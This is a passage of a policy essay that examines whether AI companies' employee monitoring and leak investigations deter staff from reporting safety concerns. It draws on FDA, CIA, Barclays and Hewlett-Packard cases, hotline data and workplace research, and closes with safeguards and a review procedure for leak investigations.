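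In March 2010 the New York Times quoted Smith in an article that discussed an application from GE Healthcare, and the company's lawyers complained about the leak. Jeffrey Shuren, who ran the FDA's device centre, told its executive officer, Ruth McKee, to find ways to identify the source and prevent further disclosures. The FDA's chief information officer and its head of information security proposed monitoring Smith's computer, and Shuren approved. Contractors installed monitoring software remotely on 22 April, the day after McKee learned of the complaint. The inspector general found no sign that anyone had considered another response.

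The contractors used Spector to take a screenshot every few seconds and record keystrokes, including passwords, though the inspector general found no evidence that anyone had opened the keystroke logs. They used EnCase to copy the contents of hard drives, and of personal USB drives plugged into FDA computers. McKee supplied the search terms: "colonography", the subject of GE's application; the letter K followed by numbers, the FDA's label for such applications; and the names of colleagues whose reports Smith might have been ghostwriting.

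These terms did not limit what Spector recorded. It took a screenshot every five seconds, or 5,760 in an eight-hour day, and the contractors could apply the terms only by looking through the images afterwards. The software captured messages to journalists and members of Congress. It also captured scientists' exchanges with their lawyers and with the Office of Special Counsel (OSC), the agency that protects federal whistleblowers, and drafts of their complaints with notes in the margins.

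On 3 June the contractors gave the FDA an interim report that sorted people by their role in these communications. The "primary" subjects were Smith, a colleague and a former employee, and the "ancillary" ones included a member of Congress. The FDA had begun monitoring a second scientist in May, and it added three more on 30 June, partly because of their emails with Smith. By then an inquiry into one leak had identified who was complaining with whom.

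Managers had early warnings. The day after the installation, the FDA's criminal investigators advised them to refer the matter to the inspector general because the suspect was also involved in ongoing whistleblower cases. On 18 May the inspector general's office declined to act because it saw no evidence of a crime and thought the disclosures raised questions under whistleblower law. It later opened an investigation at the FDA's request, but federal prosecutors declined to bring charges. The inspector general found no evidence that managers had consulted a lawyer before the monitoring began. The only legal analysis from the time was an unfinished memo dated 8 July.

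Smith lost his job when his appointment expired on 31 July 2010. The FDA didn't renew another scientist's appointment, and a third was terminated from the uniformed health service in 2011. The agency told a fourth that it would remove her but later gave her a temporary post, and the fifth stayed employed. The monitoring found evidence of leaks, and in 2011 the device centre apologised to several companies for an employee's unauthorised disclosures.

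The monitoring became public in January 2012 through a lawsuit by current and former staff. That May, files collected through the monitoring appeared on a public website, including confidential messages to Congress, the OSC and lawyers. A federal judge dismissed the suit in September 2014 because the scientists had not first used the administrative procedures open to them (Enzler, 2014, *Complaint Against FDA for Whistleblower Retaliation Rejected*). The court therefore didn't decide whether the FDA had retaliated.

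The two official reviews, both from February 2014, disagree about how serious this was. The inspector general thought managers had reasonable grounds to suspect a leak, and found no evidence that they had aimed the software at messages to Congress or the press, but criticized the use of such an intrusive tool without first getting legal advice. The Republican staff report concluded that monitoring communications with Congress and the OSC was unlawful. House Democrats defended the FDA and pointed to the inspector general's findings, according to AP's *Republicans blast FDA monitoring of whistleblowers* (2014).

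The staff report makes the stronger point that the FDA said it was investigating a past leak, but the tool it chose, Spector, recorded only what people did after it was installed. It could therefore catch only new disclosures and couldn't directly show who had leaked GE's application. The contractors' team leader explained that staff usually send such material through personal webmail, which leaves few traces, so there is fair reason to doubt that searching old records would have worked.

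#### The guidance that followed

In June 2012 the OSC sent all federal agencies a memo on monitoring. Two White House budget officials urged agencies to review it carefully (VanRoekel and Bershteyn 2012, *Office of Special Counsel Memorandum on Agency Monitoring Policies and Confidential Whistleblower*). In the memo, the OSC calls monitoring designed to target protected disclosures to the OSC or inspectors general "highly problematic". It warns that deliberately monitoring an employee's emails or files simply because she made a protected disclosure could itself count as retaliation.

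On this reading, a law against punishing reporters also limits searches for them, because an agency can break that law before it disciplines anyone. The inspector general's review interpreted the Whistleblower Protection Act similarly. But the memo's warnings concern deliberate targeting, and the FDA could answer that it had targeted Smith as a suspected leaker.

In September 2013, the FDA adopted an interim policy that requires senior managers to authorise monitoring in writing after consulting lawyers, give a factual basis for it, and keep it narrow in time and scope. The policy met the inspector general's recommendations, but the House Oversight Committee thought it did too little for whistleblowers who feared retaliation.

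### The CIA's collection of emails about whistleblowers

On 19 March 2014, CIA security staff told Charles McCullough, the inspector general for the US intelligence agencies, that they had obtained emails between his head of whistleblowing and congressional staff. Most of the emails concerned pending or developing whistleblower complaints. Eddington's article for Just Security, which quotes McCullough's notification to Congress, names the official as Meyer.

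The CIA attributed the collection to routine counterintelligence monitoring of government computers, which had prompted an inquiry. It isn't publicly clear who ordered the inquiry or what software the staff used. According to The Hill, the staff then compiled a report with excerpts from the emails, and CIA leaders were briefed on it. So even if the system collected the emails by chance, people at the CIA chose to quote them and pass them on.

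McCullough called the collection "lawful and justified", according to The Washington Times (2018). Senator Chuck Grassley thought this understated how serious it was for the CIA to read congressional emails about whistleblowers. In June 2014 Wyden and Grassley (2014) wrote to James Clapper, the Director of National Intelligence, who was planning to expand the monitoring of government staff. The senators accepted that some monitoring was necessary, but asked Clapper to make sure staff could still report waste, fraud and abuse anonymously.

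Clapper replied on 25 July that if monitoring staff came across a protected disclosure, there was "no intention" to report it to agency leaders under an insider-threat programme. Sharyl Attkisson's *CIA intercepted Congressional emails about whistleblowers in 2014* (2018) contrasts this assurance with what the CIA did, and The Hill also treats the CIA's report as contrary to it. But McCullough had described the report to Congress on 28 March, four months before Clapper wrote. The Intelligence Community Inspector General (2019) says the notifications had also gone to Clapper. He was therefore promising that agencies didn't intend to do something one of them had recently done. His wording may have been technically accurate if he regarded counterintelligence monitoring as separate from insider-threat programmes.

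The government had classified the notifications as secret, and the public did not see them for more than four years. Grassley asked for their release in April 2014 and again in April 2017, and told the Senate in May 2017 that the CIA had still not answered, according to the Congressional Record (2017). A new inspector general, Michael Atkinson, released them in November 2018.

Executive Order 13587 was already in force when the CIA collected the emails. But it only forbids seeking protected disclosures through insider-threat activities, and doesn't tell security staff what to do with one they find by accident. Clapper's assurance addressed accidental finds, but it was a statement of intention in a letter to two senators.

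The OSC updated its own guidance in February 2018, while the notifications were still secret. Kerner (2018), in *Agency Monitoring Policies and Whistleblower Disclosures*, repeated that agencies may monitor staff for legitimate purposes but must respect their right to disclose wrongdoing. The new memo also covered insider-threat programmes, according to *Insider Threat Programs Could Chill Whistleblowing, Agency Warns* by the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group that had complained a year earlier that such programmes were silencing potential whistleblowers.

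### The Barclays chief executive's search for a letter writer

On 21 June 2016 a board member at Barclays, a British bank, received a letter signed "John Q. Public" from someone who claimed to represent a long-term shareholder. It criticised the hiring of a senior executive and the role of the bank's chief executive, Jes Staley, in dealing with concerns about that person at a previous employer. Three days later the New York office received a similar letter from people who described themselves as Barclays employees.

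Staley believed that a former colleague outside the bank had written the first letter out of malice. On 28 June he asked Group Security, which investigated threats to the bank, to find the author. The next day the heads of compliance, legal and human resources met him and his chief of staff, and he was advised not to try, because the letters might count as whistleblowing. The bank's whistleblowing team also told Group Security that tracing an anonymous author was unacceptable, and the search stopped.

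The search resumed 12 days later. On 8 July compliance staff had told Staley that the letters' allegations about the hiring process appeared to be unsubstantiated. The FCA found that he mistakenly took this to mean that the bank no longer regarded the first letter as whistleblowing. On 11 July he told Group Security that he had clearance to continue, without telling compliance what he was doing.

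The security team worked mainly from the envelope. It sent the original to a Barclays employee in the United States, whose contacts found out when and where someone had bought the postage, and how much it cost. The team then tried to get video of the purchase, but on 3 August it told Staley that it couldn't obtain the footage or identify the author. *NYDFS fines Barclays US$15 million for Staley's pursuit of informant* (Hamblin, 2019) summarises an order by New York's financial regulator that explains how the bank got this help. Someone at Barclays had told a US postal inspector that the letter was "a threat to the bank" and involved potential crime, though the bank had no evidence of any.

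The regulators' accounts differ on how clearly colleagues had warned Staley. The FCA says compliance staff told him on 8 July that they wouldn't try to identify the letter's author in these circumstances, and that he failed to check whether he could do so himself. New York says the head of the whistleblowing team told him not to try, and left believing that he had agreed. KYC360's *New lessons from the Barclays whistleblowing case* dates that conversation to 9 July, two days before he restarted the search. New York also found that he wanted to know who had written each of the two letters, while the FCA found that he pursued only the first. If New York is right, a misunderstanding is a much less convincing explanation for the renewed search.

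Barclays' board found out in early 2017 and reported the matter to the regulators. In May 2018 the FCA and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), Britain's other main financial regulator, fined Staley a combined £642,430, according to the Bank of England. That was about 14% of the £4.6 million annual income the FCA used in its calculation. The regulators found that he had failed to act with due skill, care and diligence, but did not find that he had lacked integrity. Barclays cut his bonus by £500,000, and New York fined the bank $15 million, according to the BBC's *Barclays fined $15m for whistleblowing breach*.

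The regulators had no specific rule against looking for a reporter, so they punished Staley for carelessness and a conflict of interest. Barclays' own policy was stricter. It allowed the bank to identify an anonymous whistleblower only if the whistleblowing team had found the allegations both false and malicious. Staley believed they were, but he was one of the people the first letter complained about, so there was good reason to leave that judgement to someone else.

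The policy covered only employees, but whoever wrote the first letter claimed to be a shareholder. The whistleblowing team treated internal and external reports alike, partly because it couldn't tell where an anonymous letter really came from. SB 53 raises the same difficulty because it gives the right to an anonymous channel only to covered employees. A company can't check whether an anonymous reporter qualifies without learning something about who she is.

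The FCA also criticised Staley for treating the letters separately. They made similar allegations, so tracing the supposed shareholder could have exposed the employees who wrote the second letter. Similarly, an AI company looking for a newspaper's source could expose whoever wrote an internal safety report containing the same facts.

Under the PRA's *Written Notice* (2018), Barclays had to report every attempt it made from 2018 to 2020 to identify an anonymous reporter, along with the steps it took to follow its own policy. The regulators didn't ban such attempts outright. The bank also had to list any complaints of retaliation, and a senior manager had to certify that the information was complete. The bank had by then changed how it oversaw its security office.

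### Targeted searches and messages collected in passing

From the start, Staley was trying to find out who had written a complaint. The FDA used its software to monitor a suspected leaker, who it knew might also be a whistleblower, and collected his complaints because the software recorded everything on his screen. At the CIA, routine monitoring led to the emails, and the known facts don't show that anyone set out to find whistleblowers.

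A rule against deliberately looking for reporters would therefore have covered the Barclays case but probably not the other two, because the FDA could cite the leak as its reason and the CIA could say its monitoring was routine. The employer's original purpose made little difference to the people whose messages it read. The FDA's contractors still listed who was talking to whom, and the CIA's security staff still circulated excerpts about pending complaints. In both cases, limits on what security staff may do with a protected message after finding it would have mattered more.

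The CIA case also shows that monitoring the recipients of reports can be as risky as monitoring reporters. Meyer's emails could have contained information about several complainants. Compliance staff at an AI company may likewise discuss anonymous reports on email or chat systems that the company's security team monitors.

None of these cases clearly shows an employer unmasking an anonymous reporter. Smith had spoken to the press under his own name, Barclays never found its letter writer, and it isn't publicly clear whether the CIA emails revealed any complainant's identity. The cases are also unusual because they became public, through a lawsuit, an inspector general and a bank's report to its regulators, so they are no guide to how often employers carry out such searches or how often the searches succeed.

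### What does not carry over to AI developers

Many of the legal limits in the American cases apply only to the government. The Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches, restricts the FDA but not a private company that searches its own laptops. The OSC's memos and Executive Order 13587 are addressed to federal agencies. Courts have read the Whistleblower Protection Act to protect some disclosures to the press, but the Act covers federal employees, so staff at AI companies can't count on that protection.

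Federal agencies also have outside investigators. In the FDA case, congressional staff reviewed about 70,000 documents, and the inspector general received more than six terabytes of data. AI developers have no inspector general. Members of Congress can write to them, as House Democrats did after OpenAI dismissed the three safety researchers, but an employee who suspects her company is trying to identify her may have no independent official to turn to who has ready access to its logs.

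British regulators could fine Staley because senior bankers need the regulators' approval and must follow their conduct rules. SB 53 creates no comparable system for AI company executives, so an AI chief executive who did what Staley did would probably face no personal fine under the Act. An employee could sue the company, but would first have to learn about the search. In the EU, data-protection authorities could investigate the company's use of its logs, and fines for the most serious breaches can reach €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

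The secrets are different, too. Some of the information at the FDA belonged to device manufacturers, and federal law made certain disclosures a crime. The CIA's whole monitoring system existed to protect classified information. An AI company usually has a strong commercial interest in its unreleased results, some of which could help people build weapons, but the company is also the subject of many of the complaints its staff might make.

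The practical limits on these searches have weakened the most. The FDA's contractors looked through tens of thousands of screenshots by hand, and Barclays spent weeks investigating the postage on one letter. A language model could do much of the contractors' reading in hours.

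## Whether monitoring deters staff from reporting

Security logs could reduce safety reports even at a company that never uses them to identify who made a report. Staff who know the company monitors them may stay silent because they believe its records could identify them. How much harm this does depends on what the missing reports would have contained.

Studies that compare safety reporting under different levels of monitoring are hard to find. Most of the evidence comes from related work, such as hotline statistics and research on performance monitoring.

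### What staff know and believe

Most staff probably know about the monitoring. Employers electronically monitor more than two-thirds of US workers, according to LPE Project's *Your Boss is Probably Spying on You*. Staff at AI developers have more reason than most workers to know, since Meta and xAI told employees about their recording software and the press covered OpenAI's reported leak-search tool. They may still know little about what their company records. Deterrence depends on what staff believe, so a mistaken belief that the company monitors something could also discourage them from reporting.

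There is much less evidence on whether staff think the records could identify them. In its 2026 survey of staff at six AI developers, AIWI asks anyone using a work device or an insecure network to switch before answering. This shows that AIWI takes the risk seriously, but not how many employees do. AIWI also promises "no metadata collection" but says it monitors metadata on how people complete the survey, to filter out impostors. Even a group that supports whistleblowers finds it hard to verify respondents without collecting some information about them.

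In *The AI Whistleblower Initiative*, an interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, AIWI founder Karl Koch described early results from a previous survey. He said 55% of respondents didn't know their company had a whistleblowing policy, although the company said it had one. Over 90% couldn't name an organisation that supports whistleblowers, about half had little confidence in their ability to judge risks, and none was confident that the government would understand or act on a concern.

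Koch gave no sample size, and AIWI had recruited many of the respondents through its own network. A result of "none" is much weaker evidence when the sample is small. If 20 randomly chosen people had answered, as many as 14% of all staff could have had confidence in the government, at the 95% confidence level. With 200 people, the limit would be about 1.5%.

These answers mostly suggest reasons for silence unrelated to monitoring. Monitoring can't deter someone from using a reporting channel they have never heard of. SB 53's notice requirement should have made the channels better known since January 2026, at least among the safety staff it covers. But staff have other reasons to distrust them. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* pointed out that OpenAI's channels ran through its legal team, which would also have to defend the company, and that staff who lost their jobs could lose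 lucrative future payouts.

Fear of identification may have grown since Koch's interview, because OpenAI reportedly checked the phones of three safety researchers before dismissing them in 2026.

### What hotline statistics leave out

NAVEX, which runs reporting systems for employers, publishes the largest set of hotline statistics. Its *Whistleblowing & Incident Management Benchmark Report 2026* (2026) covers 2.37 million reports that 4,052 organisations received in 2025. At the median organisation, 55% of reports were anonymous. Safecall (2026), another hotline provider, gives a similar figure of 56%.

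These figures show that many people value anonymity, but a change in the anonymous share is hard to interpret. Suppose 100 people at a company are willing to report a problem, 60 of them anonymously. If monitoring deters 15 of those 60, the anonymous share falls to 45 out of 85, or 53%. If the company instead earns enough trust for seven of the 60 to give their names, the share also falls to 53%. Readers can't tell these cases apart from the share alone, because it leaves out people who stayed silent.

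Web forms are a slightly better test, because staff who worried about leaving traces on the company's network might call the telephone hotline instead. At the median organisation in NAVEX's data, 71% of web reports were anonymous, compared with 50% of hotline reports. Many people evidently feel safe enough using a web form, perhaps because they fill it in on their own phones or haven't thought about network logs.

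Overall reporting is also rising. The median organisation received 1.65 reports per 100 employees in 2025, up from 1.57 in 2024 and the highest rate NAVEX has recorded. Monitoring is therefore unlikely to have a large effect on reporting in general, though other changes, such as better-known channels or more misconduct, could hide a smaller effect.

An effect on safety reports alone would be almost impossible to detect. At NAVEX's median rate, a company with 3,000 staff would receive about 50 reports a year. Product quality and safety, the category closest to AI safety, made up only 0.69% of all reports in the data, or about one report every three years at a company that size. An AI developer would presumably receive more safety reports than that, but most of them could stop without noticeably changing the total number of reports.

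### Whether fear of identification keeps people quiet

The best evidence that monitoring deters staff from reporting comes from a study at a clothing manufacturer in Bangladesh, which did not involve security logs. For *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations*, Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues (2023) surveyed workers by phone about harassment by their direct supervisors. They asked some workers directly. For others they used "hard garbling", in which the survey system automatically records a random share of "no" answers as complaints. If a supervisor later found a complaint next to a worker's name, the worker could plausibly say that the system had put it there.

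For example, suppose the system changes 20% of "no" answers to "yes", and 5.7% of workers really do report harassment. It will record complaints for

0.057 + 0.2 × 0.943 ≈ 24.6%

of workers. Only about 23% of those complaints will be real, so a supervisor can't tell much from any one of them. The researchers can still recover the true rate, because they know how much noise they added: (0.246 − 0.2) / (1 − 0.2) ≈ 5.7%.

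VoxDev's *Providing plausible deniability empowers workers to report harassment* (2023) gives the results for the 2,245 workers in the experiment:

| Type of harassment | Workers reporting it when asked directly | Workers reporting it with hard garbling |
|---|---|---|
| Threatening behaviour | 9.9% | 13.6% |
| Physical harassment | 1.5% | 5.7% |
| Sexual harassment | 1.8% | 7.7% |

The researchers promised confidentiality to everyone, and the real risk of a leak was very low in both groups. The difference therefore probably came from what workers thought could happen to them. At a company that never misused its logs, monitoring could deter reports only through such beliefs. Some of the extra complaints could be false, since deniability also makes it safer to accuse someone unfairly. The method also works only for simple questions, because nobody could plausibly attribute a two-page report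 about a particular evaluation to a computer.

Boudreau and colleagues also tried leaving out questions that identified the worker's team, including the supervisor's name. This did not significantly increase reporting, which suggests that collecting a little less data may not reassure people who think someone could still work out their answer. Similarly, an AI company might not reassure its staff by keeping logs for less time. The result doesn't show that anonymity is useless, because the researchers still knew whom they had phoned.

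Research on electronic monitoring has mostly measured outcomes other than reporting. *The impact of electronic monitoring on employees' job satisfaction, stress, performance* (Siegel, König and Lazar, 2022) combined 70 independent samples. Monitoring had a correlation of 0.11 with stress and −0.10 with job satisfaction, where 0 means no relationship and 1 or −1 a perfect one. Monitoring therefore accounts for only about 1% of the variation in either (the square of the correlation). The correlation with performance was close to zero. For counterproductive behaviour, such as wasting company resources or working slowly on purpose, it was 0.09, based on 11 samples with 2,815 people.

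The analysis didn't include reporting as an outcome, and its results may not apply well to AI developers. Half of the studies date from 2009 or earlier, and field research has concentrated on call centres, where employers monitor staff to measure their output. The effects may be larger in real jobs than these averages suggest. The correlation between monitoring and stress was 0.16 in field studies and zero in laboratory studies, perhaps because students risk little in an hour-long experiment.

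Monitoring could also reduce reporting among people who aren't afraid of being traced. In *Monitoring Employees Makes Them More Likely to Break Rules*, Thiel, Bonner and colleagues (2022) gave 200 US employees a series of tasks and told half of them that they would be under electronic surveillance. The monitored group were more likely to cheat when they had the chance, and more likely to say that the person overseeing the surveillance was responsible for their behaviour. Treating them fairly made them less likely to cheat. If monitored staff feel less responsible for their own conduct, they may also feel less responsible for reporting a danger, but the experiment did not test this.

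None of this means AI developers should stop monitoring for theft. Thiel and colleagues accept that monitoring can deter specific acts, such as theft by restaurant workers.

Who can see the data may matter more than how much the company collects. *Article published* (2025), from the German university FAU, describes a study in which Wolff, Niessen and colleagues presented 886 people with imaginary workplaces. Participants saw monitoring as a greater invasion of privacy, and felt more anxious about being judged, when managers had access to the data. The study measured reactions to a scenario, not what people would do at work.

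Researchers could use the same design to study reporting directly. They could describe a safety problem to staff at AI developers, vary who can open the security logs in the scenario, and ask the staff whether they would report the problem. Detecting a fall in willingness from 60% to 50% would take about 770 people, at the conventional 5% significance level and 80% power. That is feasible across several companies, though people may not act as they say they would.

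### Which reports a company would lose

A small deterrent could do a lot of harm because so few people can see the most serious problems. Koch estimated that the core group numbers a few thousand worldwide, and that dozens might eventually speak out about the most critical issues. He said that at least one leading developer's monitoring was broken for three to four weeks after a major release. Outsiders would have had little chance of discovering that.

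If 40 people would otherwise report serious problems over the next few years and monitoring deters 10% of them, four reports will be missing. At the median organisation in NAVEX's data, investigators substantiated 34% of anonymous reports, compared with 50% of named ones. If the missing reports were as reliable as the anonymous ones, one or two of the four would have been right. The 34% may be too high, though, because NAVEX leaves out cases that investigators closed for lack of information, and anonymous reports probably make up a large share of those.

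Monitoring may also make the reports that do arrive less specific. An employee who fears that access logs will identify her might leave out a document's title, the date and the test score. The hotline would still count her report, so its statistics would not show this loss either. Monitoring probably deters specific reports most, and those are the most useful.

Other employees may take their concerns outside the company. AIWI identified 16 cases between March 2025 and February 2026 in which AI insiders raised safety concerns anonymously through journalists. Monitoring had not stopped them from speaking out. Some may have tried an internal channel first, but any who avoided one out of fear gave up legal protection, and their employers lost the chance to fix the problem before it became public.

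### How logs can protect a reporter

Logs can also help a reporter by showing that she was right. This is particularly useful when she is anonymous, because investigators often can't ask her anything. At the median organisation in NAVEX's data, the reporter returned to the system after only 31% of anonymous reports. She may also have no colleague to back her up. In the clothing company, among teams where at least one worker reported harassment, a second worker did so in only 8% to 17%, depending on the type of harassment. If a safety researcher reports that a manager hid a bad test result, an access log could show that the manager opened the result before signing the safety review.

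Records can expose retaliation too. Organisations in NAVEX's data substantiated 16% of retaliation complaints. Some of the rest were presumably unfounded, but a manager's motive is also hard to prove. A log showing that a manager searched for the reporter's name the day before giving her a poor review would be strong evidence of retaliation. Much of what is known about the FDA managers who approved the monitoring of scientists comes from the agency's own records.

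An employee whom the company wrongly suspects may need the logs as well. In a more ordinary setting, a manager in Wyoming told Cowboy State Daily's *Monitoring Workers A Growing Trend, But Wyoming Researcher Finds It Often Backfires* (2022) that monitoring records can prove someone was working when the time clock failed to register it. In a leak investigation, the evidence would usually be less conclusive. Suppose an investigator thinks there is a 30% chance that an employee leaked a document, then finds that she never opened it. If 90% of leakers would have opened it, compared with 40% of innocent staff, the chance that she is the leaker falls to

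(0.3 × 0.1) / (0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.6) ≈ 7%.

But the company controls this evidence. An employee may not be able to get it without a lawsuit, and by then the company may have deleted it. Logs also help her only after she has reported or come under suspicion, whereas monitoring can deter her earlier, while she is deciding whether to report. For the logs to offset that deterrent, staff would need to know that the logs could support them and trust the company to use them that way.

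Even without any logs, some staff would stay silent because they expect colleagues to recognise them. The workers in Bangladesh had reason to fear their supervisors rather than software. One respondent to AIWI's earlier survey expected subtle, indirect consequences from using official channels. A manager who recognises a complaint can impose such consequences without opening a log. An untraceable hotline gives little protection to a researcher who has already raised the same concern in three team meetings.

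## Separating the security team from safety reports by rule and reporting line

A company can't stop a manager from recognising a colleague's complaint, but it can decide who receives safety reports and who may search the logs. The claim that such rules can keep the security team away from reporters rests on four premises:

1. People outside the security team can receive safety reports and follow them up.
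2. The company can forbid the security team to search for the people who wrote them.
3. Executives can't override that ban.
4. Someone will notice if the security team or an executive breaks it.

All four premises have to hold. The ban won't protect someone who accuses the chief executive if the chief executive can lift it, and if nobody checks compliance, it depends on the good faith of people with access to the logs. Banks, prosecutors and government inspectors have kept similar separations for decades, and their experience suggests where each premise is weak.

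### Receiving reports outside the security team

The first premise is the easiest to meet. OpenAI's Compliance team runs its anonymous line. At Anthropic, according to AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025), reports go through NAVEX's software to the Responsible Scaling Officer (Jared Kaplan at the time), or to the company's president if they concern that officer.

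Following up on a report is harder, because the recipient needs expert help. A compliance officer usually can't judge whether a model's result on a biological-weapons test is alarming, so under OpenAI's policy Compliance reviews safety concerns with subject-matter experts. Those experts will often be the reporter's close colleagues. If the report is about weak security, as Leopold Aschenbrenner's memo was, they may be the security team.

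The recipient can reduce this risk by passing on a question instead of the report. Compliance could ask for every evaluation of a model and compare them with the safety review, without mentioning the complaint. For a report about weak security, it could commission an outside test of the access controls. An expert may still guess why Compliance is asking, but regular spot checks would make that somewhat harder. If Compliance already asks about 20 randomly chosen evaluations a year, one more request won't stand out much.

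Some organisations set up an ombuds office, a confidential adviser outside the management chain. An ombuds usually keeps no records that identify visitors and doesn't formally investigate, which leaves a security team little to find. But under the profession's usual standards, telling the ombuds doesn't count as notifying the company. A researcher who tells nobody else may therefore not have made a report that SB 53 protects, since the Act covers internal reports to people with authority over her or the power to investigate. The conversation may also not stay secret, because in *Carman v. McDonnell Douglas* (1997) the Eighth Circuit, a federal appeals court, refused to recognise a legal privilege for what employees tell a company ombuds. An ombuds is therefore more useful for early advice than for receiving reports.

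### Forbidding the search

A company can write a one-sentence rule that bans searching for the people who file safety reports. OpenAI's policy already treats misuse of staff's personal data as misconduct, and an unauthorised search of this kind might count. But an analyst can type the same query to find a newspaper's source as to find someone who filed a safety report. A ban that depends on the analyst's purpose is easy to get around, because there is nearly always another purpose to cite, as there was at the FDA.

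A better rule would ban particular acts, whatever the reason for them. The company could forbid the security team to hold the text of a safety report, look up who visited the reporting page, or read Compliance's messages about reports. Investigators rarely need to do any of these things to trace a leak. The rule would need a narrow exception for a report that contained, say, a threat of violence, and someone outside security should approve any use of the exception. These bans would not cover searches of who opened a document, which leak investigators often do need.

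Banks have long experience with this kind of ban. Since 1988, US law has required securities firms to keep written policies against the misuse of inside information, and banks separate the staff who lend to companies or advise them from the staff who trade shares. Information still gets through these barriers. *Know Your Customer*, by Haselmann, Leuz and Schreiber, compared German banks' trades with their lending and found that banks built up positions in their borrowers' shares in the two weeks before good news, even when it was unscheduled, and did the opposite before bad news. *Institutional Stock Trading on Loan Market Information*, by Ivashina and Sun (2011), studied investors who both lend to companies and trade their shares. Those who had taken part in renegotiating a company's loan later outperformed other managers in its shares by about 5.4% a year.

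The evidence is mixed. In *Examining the Dark Side of Financial Markets*, Griffin, Shu and Topaloglu (2012) found little sign that investment banks or their clients traded on what the banks had learned from advising and lending. They suggested that investors are reluctant to use inside information in ways that others can trace. If so, an information barrier works better when people expect someone to check the records.

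An AI company's barrier would have one advantage over a bank's, because a security analyst makes no money by crossing it. However, breaches would be much harder to detect. Economists could find the banks' leaks because markets record trades and prices, but nobody keeps a comparable record of managers who work out who filed a safety report and then pass that person over for promotion.

### Stopping executives from overriding the ban

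The third premise is the weakest because Security, Compliance and Legal normally all report ultimately to the chief executive. At Barclays, the search for the letter writer resumed when the chief executive told the security team he had clearance.

Requiring two approvals helps only if the second person is free to disagree. Suppose each of two approvers would wrongly accept 30% of improper requests. If they decide independently, 9% (0.3 × 0.3) would get through. If the second follows the first, or both give in to the same executive, the figure stays at 30%.

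A company could instead give the decision to independent directors. A board committee could appoint someone for a fixed term to approve searches, keep the power to dismiss that person, and hire its own lawyers. This would probably have stopped a search like the one at Barclays. The arrangement works less well when the board itself wants to identify the source. In 2005 and 2006, Hewlett-Packard's chair, Patricia Dunn, had investigators look for a director who was talking to journalists. The investigators got directors' and journalists' phone records by impersonating them. Kevin Hunsaker, a company lawyer and its director of ethics, helped run the inquiry. Hewlett-Packard later paid $14.5 million to settle a civil case brought by California.

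Outside lawyers don't solve this, because they represent the company or its board, not the reporter. AIWI also points out that OpenAI's policy doesn't rule out the company claiming attorney–client privilege over discussions of reports and investigations. In a retaliation lawsuit, that privilege could keep the employee from getting evidence of a search.

Federal inspectors general have stronger protection than any company officer is likely to get. The heads of most agencies can't stop their investigations, and inspectors general may not reveal who complained without that person's consent unless they decide that disclosure is unavoidable. But the president can still remove them. In April 2020, President Trump removed Michael Atkinson, who had released the CIA notifications, months after Atkinson told Congress about a whistleblower's complaint concerning Trump. In January 2025, Trump dismissed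 about 17 inspectors general without giving Congress the 30 days' notice the law requires. A federal judge ruled the dismissals unlawful that September but did not reinstate the inspectors general.

An AI company therefore can't honestly promise that its leaders could never lift the ban. It could promise that lifting the ban would require a written decision by named directors, which a court could later order the company to produce. It could also put the ban in employment contracts. AIWI notes that an internal policy doesn't create enforceable rights unless it says so explicitly and the employment contract doesn't disclaim them.

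### Noticing a breach

A whistleblower can't tell whether someone has tried to identify her. Barclays' board learned of its chief executive's search for a whistleblower only several months after it had ended. A company that waits for complaints about such searches will mostly hear from people who have already suffered retaliation.

An outside auditor could look for breaches directly by checking a random sample of the security team's searches of staff records. If the auditor checks 10% of searches and recognises every improper one, someone who runs a single improper search has a 10% chance of being caught, rising to 1 − 0.9⁴ ≈ 34% for four searches and 1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88% for 20. Random checks are therefore good at catching repeated misuse but would probably miss a single well-aimed query, which may be all someone needs with a tool like OpenAI's reported leak-search tool.

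The auditor could review every search in a formal leak investigation, since even a large company probably opens few of these, and check a random sample of the other searches. With the board committee's agreement, it could also test the ban by sending a fictitious safety report through the anonymous line and seeing whether anyone looks for the author. Such tests would waste some of Compliance's time, and staff who heard about them might worry that Compliance would dismiss a real report as a test. But they would provide direct evidence on the fourth premise, which is otherwise very hard to get.

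These measures would not catch a manager who works out from memory who wrote a report, or who asks a friend in security to look something up and tell nobody. They also depend on the security team being unable to edit the record of its own searches.

### A check before each leak investigation

The procedure below is one way to put the premises into practice. It needs two people outside the security team who answer to a board committee. The *reviewer*, who might be an outside lawyer, can see the register of safety reports, but the *approver* can't.

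1. Someone outside security receives each safety report and enters it in a register that only the recipients and the reviewer can open.
2. Before the security team looks for the source of a leak, it writes down what got out, where it appeared and what harm it could do. If someone seems to be copying weights, the team can block the transfer and lock the account immediately, and must send its written request within a day.
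3. The reviewer asks whether the disclosure could itself be a protected report, for example because the recipient was a regulator, and separately checks the register for the same facts.
4. The reviewer can refuse the request only because of something in the request itself, never because of something in the register. Otherwise the reviewer gives a standard answer after a standard delay.
5. The approver decides from the written request alone, and lists which records the investigation may cover and for which dates.
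6. An outside analyst who works for the reviewer runs any search that produces a list of staff. The analyst starts with signs that someone sent the information out, and needs fresh approval to look at who merely read it. The security team receives only the names of people against whom there is evidence of passing it on.
7. An investigator who comes across a reporter by accident stops, tells only the reviewer, and leaves the case. The reviewer removes the material before someone else takes over, and warns the reporter through the anonymous channel.
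8. Complaints about the procedure go to an independent director who has no part in approving searches. Staff can make them anonymously.

The fourth step matters most, because a refusal can reveal the report that it is meant to protect. Suppose that 10% of proposed leak investigations involve the same facts as a safety report. If the reviewer restricts all of those and a random share *r* of the others, the chance that a restricted investigation overlaps with a report is

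0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × *r*).

If the reviewer restricts only the investigations that overlap with a report (*r* = 0), the security team can be certain that a report exists whenever it sees a restriction. If the reviewer also restricts 30% of the others, the chance that a restricted investigation overlaps with a report falls to about 27%. If the reviewer restricts every investigation, the chance is 10%, which is what the security team would have guessed without seeing the restriction. But restricting every investigation makes them all slower and more expensive, including the great majority in which nobody has reported anything.

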